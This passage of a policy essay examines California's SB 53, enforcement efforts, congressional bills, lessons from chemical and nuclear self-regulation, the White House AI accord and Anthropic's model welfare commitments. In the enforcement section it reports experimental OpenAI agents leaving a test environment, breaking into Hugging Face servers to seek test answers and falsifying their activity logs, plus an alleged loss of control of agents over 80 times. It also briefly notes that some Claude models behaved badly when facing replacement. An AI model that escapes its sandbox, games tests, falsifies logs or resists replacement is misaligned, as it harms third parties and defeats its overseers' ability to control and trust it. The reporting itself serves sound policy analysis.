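SB 53 limits this somewhat. A company can't skip an awkward topic, and it must publish summaries of its assessments. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, although a promise to do what is "appropriate" is hard to prove false.

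An early dispute shows how ambiguity can help a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman had described it as the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI should have added safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

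OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the requirement as applying only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and concluded from indirect tests that this one could not. That reading may be correct, but OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied. The Midas Project could complain to the attorney general but had no right to sue for the penalty.

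Anthropic dealt with the risk differently, by separating its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and set out what the company considered good practice, which could go beyond the law or differ from it.

Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally binding framework lets a company set itself an ambitious goal without risking a penalty if it falls short, so it has less reason to make the goal vague. The drawback is that the law probably doesn't require Anthropic to follow the better-known document, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who knows that California requires companies to obey their frameworks could easily assume that this includes everything in that policy.

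The law partly covers the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty for claiming to follow the policy when it did not. A court might also have to decide whether the policy itself counts as a framework, since SB 53 defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

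As the laws arrived, several companies published fuller safety frameworks but loosened their pledges to pause.

The clearest example is Anthropic's pause pledge. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic made the pledge conditional on its rivals' conduct. The law could at most have required the company to publish an explanation, which it did anyway. SB 53 probably didn't cause the change, since Anthropic gave other reasons, but the law did nothing to prevent it.

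A regulator could reduce the problem by setting minimum content for safety frameworks, such as a specific response for each threshold a model might cross. New York's financial regulator may be able to do this under its rule-making power. In California, the legislature would have to amend the law.

### Enforcement so far

The most serious test of SB 53 began in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of an internal test, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. The models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

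It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused no reported deaths or injuries. The fourth, which covers deception, fits better. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported METR's finding that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. California would still have to show that this deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might answer that the models were being tested, though the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception.

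Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. State lawmakers said it was "unclear" whether companies were following the existing law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents, which should provide more information but will be anonymous.

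In August, Iowa's attorney general also led a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. An unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute, so the case could still involve SB 53.

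The older laws are useful to Bonta because he wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty when a company breaks its framework or reporting duties. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies, an accusation close to the central concern of SB 53.

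The suit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. If SB 53 had clearly covered these incidents, OpenAI would have had to report each one within 15 days, and Bonta would have had less need for subpoenas. The company replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

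As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. This could mean that companies have complied, that violations are hard to prove, or that the attorney general has had other priorities. The law has been in effect for eleven months, which is a short time in which to judge.

Private groups can't collect the SB 53 penalty, so they need other legal grounds. On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Published frameworks could help plaintiffs in cases like this even where SB 53 gives them no right to sue. A company that ignored its own written precautions would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

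The attack also changed OpenAI's position on the law. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for competitors to catch up. Whatever the motive, support from such a large company, while it lasts, helps the law's defenders.

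### How long enacted policies last

Putting a framework into law makes it more durable only if the law itself lasts. To find out how long policies last, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900. Each passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

Close votes provide a natural experiment. A policy that passes with 50.5% of the vote and another that fails with 49.5% probably had similar support, and something as minor as the weather might have decided either result. If many more of the narrow winners are in force decades later, passing the vote is the likely reason. A comparison of all successful and unsuccessful proposals would mostly show that popular policies last longer.

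Freitas-Groff found that passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by roughly 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the policies that had barely failed became law within a few years or decades, but few did after that. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

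Freitas-Groff found that the explanation that best fit this persistence was that people stopped paying attention. Proposals reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, and once it fades, few politicians want to reopen the question. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or created their own support, which is surprising given the research on policy feedback.

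SB 53 might therefore last even if it never attracts devoted supporters. But public interest in AI is growing, and policies were less likely to last when they had received heavy news coverage or directly affected many people. Failed proposals were more likely to come back in a weaker form when legislators could bargain over the details. SB 53 itself came about this way after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so California might eventually have adopted a framework law even if SB 53 had failed.

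A law can also stay in force after it stops being useful. SB 53 covers models based on how much computing power was used to train them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less, the law could stay in force for decades without covering those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

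The study gives no comparable figure for corporate promises. Freitas-Groff guessed that company policies don't last as long as laws. The record of the pause pledge fits that guess, but nobody has compared company policies and laws with the same method.

### Federal preemption and the bills in Congress

Congress could override the state frontier laws with a single statute. SB 53 has a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it, although this would be true without the clause. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A defence contract could therefore release a company from some of its duties under the law without a vote in Congress.

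The first major attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't repeal SB 53, so agencies would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

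Preemption came up again in Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. SB 53 would have been an obvious target of that block.

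The following month, the two introduced one part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act. It would have required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. California had dropped audits from SB 53, so the federal bill was stricter on this point. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

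Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals in early December. These proposals no longer threaten stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would require.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
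| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Giving a regulator the power to block a model would restore much of what the state laws left out, and a company couldn't remove that power by revising its own framework. The regulator could still use it too rarely, or lack the expertise to know when to use it.

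Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December. Their sponsors may have to accept preemption to win more votes, as the June draft suggests. If Congress adopted the revised FRONTIER Act with a preemption clause, companies could lose their binding duties under state law without gaining any binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would go much further, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

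## Which features made self-regulation hold in other industries

Until Congress passes a law on frontier AI, American developers will largely regulate themselves where state law leaves the choice to them. Two other industries began regulating themselves after disasters. Chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, and electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. Studies of Responsible Care found that its members made less progress on pollution than non-members. The nuclear institute has a much better reputation, but its effect is harder to measure.

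### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide was the plant's majority owner. Canadian chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988.

Members agreed to follow six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and transport. The codes described the management systems a company should have but set no limits on emissions. Each company judged its own progress and reported it to the association. Through the 1990s the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

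King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than average for their sector. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined.

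A comparison like this can mislead because companies chose whether to join, and those that expected trouble with pollution may have most wanted the programme's good name. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies, 140 of which joined. They predicted whether a company would join from the pollution record of its other plants, which should affect that decision but not directly affect emissions at the plant under study. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Emissions in the whole sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption about other plants, which could be wrong if,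 for example, one careless manager ran several of a company's plants.

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. The programme apparently worked where companies already had a strong reason to improve and needed help doing it. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours.

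In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring independent auditors to certify each member's management system, with checks at its headquarters and a sample of its sites. Members also had to publish some results. A company could no longer keep its good standing just by reporting progress. However, the auditors certify the system, not the emissions, so a plant that tracks its pollution very well can still produce a lot of it. Both pollution studies end before the change, so they can't show whether it helped.

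### The nuclear institute

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

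About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. Some work for the institute, and others are engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who know from experience where a struggling plant is likely to cut corners. The team watches shifts in the control room, follows repair jobs and interviews staff. The institute then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to sit among his peers.

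A bad rating also costs a utility money, because the mutual insurer that the utilities own takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to the institute. The federal Price-Anderson Act gives the companies another reason to care about each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute to the compensation. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the best-known history of the institute.

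The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, can close a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute relied on this power. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then told the owner's board of directors that management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. The institute's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money every day.

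### How much credit the institute deserves

The industry's record improved. In 2010 the institute's head, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical reactor in the early 1980s shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of the electricity it could have. By 2010 a typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced more than 91%. Workers also received much less radiation.

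Nobody can say how much of this was due to the institute. Every utility joined, so members can't be compared with non-members as they could be for Responsible Care. After the accident, the federal regulator also ordered many changes to equipment, control rooms and training, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Companies learned from experience and closed some of their worst reactors. They also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts.

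The inspections also had serious gaps. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of an American football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water. Neither the institute nor the federal regulator had caught the damage as it grew.

The institute may also have delayed a binding rule. In 1985 the regulator left the approval of training programmes to the institute instead of issuing a regulation. A court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required a binding rule, and the regulator adopted one in 1993. The rule largely matched what plants were already doing.

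The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that the model would not transfer easily. Oil companies compete and guard their technology, whereas most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and could share what they learned without helping a rival. The commission also thought the oil industry's main lobbying group should not run the new body, but the industry set up its safety centre inside that group.

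### What club theory adds

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat programmes like these as clubs. To join, a company must do more than the law requires. In return it shares the club's good name, which companies outside the club can't use. That name has value only while outsiders believe that members behave better, so the club needs a way to catch members that don't. Potoski and Prakash list three tools for this: outside audits, publication of the results, and penalties.

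An invented example shows why a club without these tools attracts the wrong companies. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a company with a good reputation and 30 to one with a bad reputation. Following the rules would cost the reputable company 5 and the disreputable one 40. If nobody checks, the disreputable company joins, ignores the rules and gains 30. If inspectors are certain to catch cheating, it stays out, because following the rules would cost it 10 more than membership is worth. If inspectors catch cheating only half the time and the only penalty is expulsion, it can still expect to gain 15 by joining and cheating. A fine would have to exceed 30 to deter it.

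Responsible Care probably suffered from adverse selection in the 1990s. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but not more likely to join a forestry programme that had expelled members for breaking its rules.

Penalties are not always essential. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. It requires outside audits, but companies don't have to publish the results. Certified American facilities cut their toxic emissions more than uncertified ones. An audit may help simply because staff prepare for it.

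Audits and penalties come directly from the theory. A small group is a third condition, because research on collective action finds that cooperation is easier in one. The nuclear case adds two more, a shared reputation and a regulator with the power to step in. The two programmes compare on these five conditions as follows.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute |
|---|---|---|
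| Few members | Well over 100 companies | About 55 utilities at first, fewer later |
| Shared reputation | Some, since the public distrusted the whole industry | Strong, with shared insurance and liability |
| Outside monitoring | None, as companies assessed themselves | Regular inspections by institute staff and other utilities |
| Real sanctions | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Poor ratings in front of peers, higher premiums, pressure on directors |
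| Credible threat of law | Pollution laws, but no regulator backing the codes | A regulator that could close a plant |

These two programmes differ on nearly every condition, so comparing them can't show which one matters most. The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising lasted for decades without outside inspectors, perhaps because anyone with a radio or a television could spot a breach. Monitoring matters much more when the conduct is hidden, as it usually is inside an AI company.

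### When cooperation breaks antitrust law

The stronger a club's rules and penalties are, the more it can look like a cartel. The National Association of Broadcasters ran a voluntary code that limited how much advertising American television stations showed. One rule barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code restricted the supply of advertising time and raised its price. In March 1982 a federal judge held that the rule on multiple products broke antitrust law regardless of its actual effect on prices. The association suspended its advertising standards and agreed in a settlement later that year to abandon them.

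The association dropped useful rules along with the questionable one. The code had limited advertising during children's programmes, and Congress did not restore limits by law until 1990. The association also gave up its standards for programme content, which the government had not challenged.

Republican attorneys general made a similar accusation against the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, but no court ever ruled that it had broken the law. An AI safety rule would be easier to defend than a limit on commercials if it dealt with a specific danger. An agreement to delay releasing models would be riskier, because it directly limits what companies sell. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, or ask Congress for an exemption.

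### The White House accord under the five conditions

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, it commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
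- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The accord meets the condition of having few members. Its six companies can watch each other far more easily than the chemical manufacturers could. But Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers did not sign, and a small group is less useful if strong competitors outside it can ignore its rules.

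The companies that signed the AI commitments share a reputation only in part. Public fear of AI tends to fall on all of them, and an accident at one could bring new laws for everyone. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling reporters that developers were "moving together as one". But customers who lose trust in one company's model can switch to another's, so an accident at one company may bring its rivals more business. The companies also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared insurance and liability, which would make every signatory pay for one company's failure.

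Outside monitoring is the accord's most promising part, but nobody can judge it yet. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as the company designed it. The accord doesn't specify what a control must achieve, and it doesn't require companies to publish the findings. Each company also chooses its own auditor and might prefer a lenient one, whereas a nuclear plant can't choose its inspectors.

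In September, shortly before the signing, Elon Musk called for the leading American companies and "three or four" Chinese ones to test each other's models before release, which would be closer to the nuclear model (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Competitors would be well qualified to find faults, but they would also see each other's unreleased products and might benefit from delaying them. Utilities with local monopolies did not have this problem.

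The AI commitments lack sanctions. Duball reports that neither the signatories nor the White House announced any means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to treat a broken public promise as deception. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She said they also need, among other things, common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement that faults be fixed.

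The board committees might provide a sanction from inside the company, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. The nuclear institute prevailed at Peach Bottom by going to the directors. This would be much harder at Meta, where the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes and could remove directors who voted against him.

The threat of federal legislation was weak when the companies signed, because Trump opposed it and Congress was deadlocked. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord says only that it "may make sense" to write its steps into law over time. A company that ignores those steps therefore has little reason to expect a federal rule as a consequence. The bills that members of Congress had proposed by December make the threat somewhat more credible.

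States and the European Union add to the pressure. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes Illinois's S.B. 315 as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models. A company that has to hire an auditor for Illinois can't save much by abandoning the audit it promised the White House. Federal preemption of state law could remove this pressure.

Supporters see the accord as a reasonable beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open. Zuckerberg also described it as a start. Responsible Care began with weak rules too. It added outside certification only after well over a decade, and the evidence suggests that its members did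 worse on pollution in the meantime.

### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no deadlines for nine weeks. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

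Deadlines make failure easier to recognise, as they did for European carmakers. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has named an auditor. But these deadlines are for setting up a process, so a company can meet all five without changing how it trains or releases a model. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and no stated consequence if they find a serious fault.

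The task force partly substitutes for the missing regulator, because officials can at least ask each company why it is late, but it has no announced power to penalise companies. Trump's interest may matter more, since these companies depend on the federal government for contracts, export decisions and much else. Pressure that depends on one president's attention could disappear when he leaves office, or he could use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

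Some signatories have meanwhile made further promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Microsoft also signed them. More signatures mean that more companies have promised to act responsibly, but they don't add the inspections or penalties that the accord lacks.

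METR's November reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of outside monitoring so far, though METR had begun reviewing the company's risk reports before the accord.

### The proposed standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger arrangement based on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted a US-led body to examine frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary.

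FINRA, the American brokerage industry's private self-regulator, depends heavily on the law. Almost every American broker that deals with the public has to belong to it, and it can fine members or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A private self-regulator without this legal support would have much less power.

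Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for more coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order that might have provided it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

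| Condition | White House accord | Proposed standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Met, but important developers are missing | Met by the three founders, with later membership unknown |
| Shared reputation | Partly met | Partly met |
| Outside monitoring | Promised, too early to judge | Planned, too early to judge |
| Real sanctions | Missing | Not yet known |
| Credible threat of law | Weak in Washington, stronger in some states and the EU | Same, without the federal overseer the founders wanted |

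Membership could become a serious problem for an AI standards body. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stays out, the founders would accept checks that a large competitor avoids. The nuclear institute never had this problem because all the utilities joined and their insurer required membership.

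The body would be most useful for monitoring, where it could fill the largest gap in the accord. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. If the six signatories used only certified auditors and asked them to apply a common standard, an audit would check a company's controls against that standard as well as against the company's own intentions. Nobody has announced such a link between the body and the accord.

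Some of the technical content a common standard needs could come from outside the industry. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not seek to make any of this practice compulsory.

The founders have not said what the body could do to a company that breaks its rules. Withdrawing a certificate would hurt the company if insurers, large customers or governments required one. Otherwise the body would rely on embarrassment, much as Responsible Care did in the 1990s. Who pays for the body and who chooses its leaders will matter too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator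 worked.

Commentators disagree about whether the lack of a government overseer is a weakness. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. White House control is a fair worry if officials might use safety rules to reward or punish particular companies. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, argued from the example of finance that self-regulatory organisations could play a narrow role but could not replace public oversight. The nuclear case supports Steele on the need for a regulator, but the nuclear regulator was an independent commission, which partly answers Gadinis's concern.

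Self-regulating without the government also increases the antitrust risk. The accord itself poses little risk, because each company runs its own controls and hires its own auditor, but a body that could delay a competitor's model would pose much more. Courts give FINRA considerable protection because Congress authorised it and a federal agency supervises its rules. Three rivals that privately agreed on when new models could go on sale would have no such protection, so their lawyers may advise them to keep the body's penalties weak.

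## Commitments on the welfare of AI systems

Nearly all the promises companies have made about the welfare of their own models come from Anthropic. These promises rest on the possibility that an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally, and nobody knows how to test whether one does.

Experts disagree about how likely AI systems are to have subjective experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have such experience. In another survey, reported in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within ten years. The first group included people who study digital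 minds professionally, and they may have chosen the subject because they already thought such minds were possible.

### What Anthropic has promised

Kyle Fish joined Anthropic in September 2024 as its first full-time employee working on AI welfare, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. The following April, Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) announced a research programme to study when the welfare of AI systems deserves moral consideration, what to make of models' apparent preferences and signs of distress, and what inexpensive steps the company could take in the meantime.

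In August 2025 Anthropic gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. In simulated conversations before release, Opus 4 had tended to end harmful exchanges when researchers let it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is available only in the consumer chat apps. The model may use it only when several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. It is not supposed to end the chat if someone may be in immediate danger. The user can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic calls the feature an "ongoing experiment", so it has not promised to keep it.

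Anthropic made the firmest promise in November 2025. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) committed the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about how the company develops and uses future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

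Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise and called model welfare the most speculative. The other three were safety, users and research. Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, so retiring models more gently might improve safety. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. The promise could therefore last even if Anthropic concluded that its models have no welfare.

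Within three months, Anthropic had changed the wording slightly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, repeats the promise with an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. Such a duty could arise, since American regulators have already made companies delete algorithms built on improperly collected data. The constitution also adds that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even if the company goes out of business.

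The constitution's other commitments are much looser. Anthropic says it will "try to" explain its reasoning to Claude, find ways for Claude to register disagreement, seek its feedback on major decisions and give it more autonomy as trust grows. An outsider would struggle to show that the company had not tried. The constitution also includes an apology that applies if Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and Anthropic has added unnecessarily to the burdens it bears.

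Anthropic has so far done somewhat more than it promised. It tried out the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who would miss the model. Anthropic produced both. On 5 January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the whole process, but kept it available to paying subscribers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model's answers expressed an interest in writing outside conversations with users. The company suggested a blog and agreed to post the model's weekly essays unedited for at least three months. It made no commitment to do the same for later models.

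### Whether other companies have followed

There is little sign that other AI companies are competing to match or exceed Anthropic's commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the November promises went beyond anything at other AI labs. Fortune (2026) still described Anthropic in January as the only leading developer with a model welfare team, although Google has researchers who work on the subject. Elon Musk came closest to imitating Anthropic when he responded to the chat-ending feature by saying that xAI's model, Grok, would get a similar option, but a chief executive's remark is weaker than even an informal policy.

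Other companies have done some of the same things for reasons other than welfare. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was ending conversations in 2023 because long or hostile exchanges tended to produce strange replies. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from its chatbot in 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for historians. Storing old weights may well be common, since they are valuable and take up little space. But companies don't seem to criticise each other for deleting them, so keeping them is not yet a norm.

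### The case against welfare measures

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI thinks companies should move in the opposite direction. In an August 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, he argued that developers could soon build "seemingly conscious AI" that would remember its user, speak fluently about its feelings and appear to have goals of its own. He saw no evidence that any existing system was conscious, but he worried that many people would come to believe AI systems were, and would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship.

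He described research on model welfare as premature and dangerous. He argued that it would feed some users' delusions, make others more dependent on chatbots, create a new political division, and draw attention away from the rights of people and animals, whose capacity to suffer is not in doubt. He wanted companies to stop suggesting that their models might be conscious and to design them to break the illusion of consciousness.

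Suleyman also proposes an early voluntary norm. He agrees with Anthropic that companies should settle their practices before the technology spreads, but disagrees about which practices. They differ on whether the chance that a model has experiences is large enough to justify any precaution, and on whether precautions make users more likely to believe that it does. The effect on users varies considerably between measures. People chatting with Claude can't tell whether Anthropic keeps old weights in storage, but a newsletter of a retired model's reflections is much more likely to encourage the belief, as Suleyman fears.

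Commercial motives complicate both positions. A company that sells AI companions might profit from making them seem conscious, while an office software company might profit if nobody asks whether its AI is conscious. Anthropic concedes in Claude's constitution that its commercial incentives might affect which traits it brings out in Claude.

### Acting early or waiting

Oscar Delaney's *Is AI welfare work puntable?* sets out the case for postponing all work on AI welfare. Consciousness is a notoriously hard problem, and much more capable AI may be able to do the equivalent of millions of years of human research on AI welfare in a few months or years. There are also far fewer models today than might exist eventually. On this view, people should first make sure that AI doesn't escape human control, then take time to work out what they owe to it.

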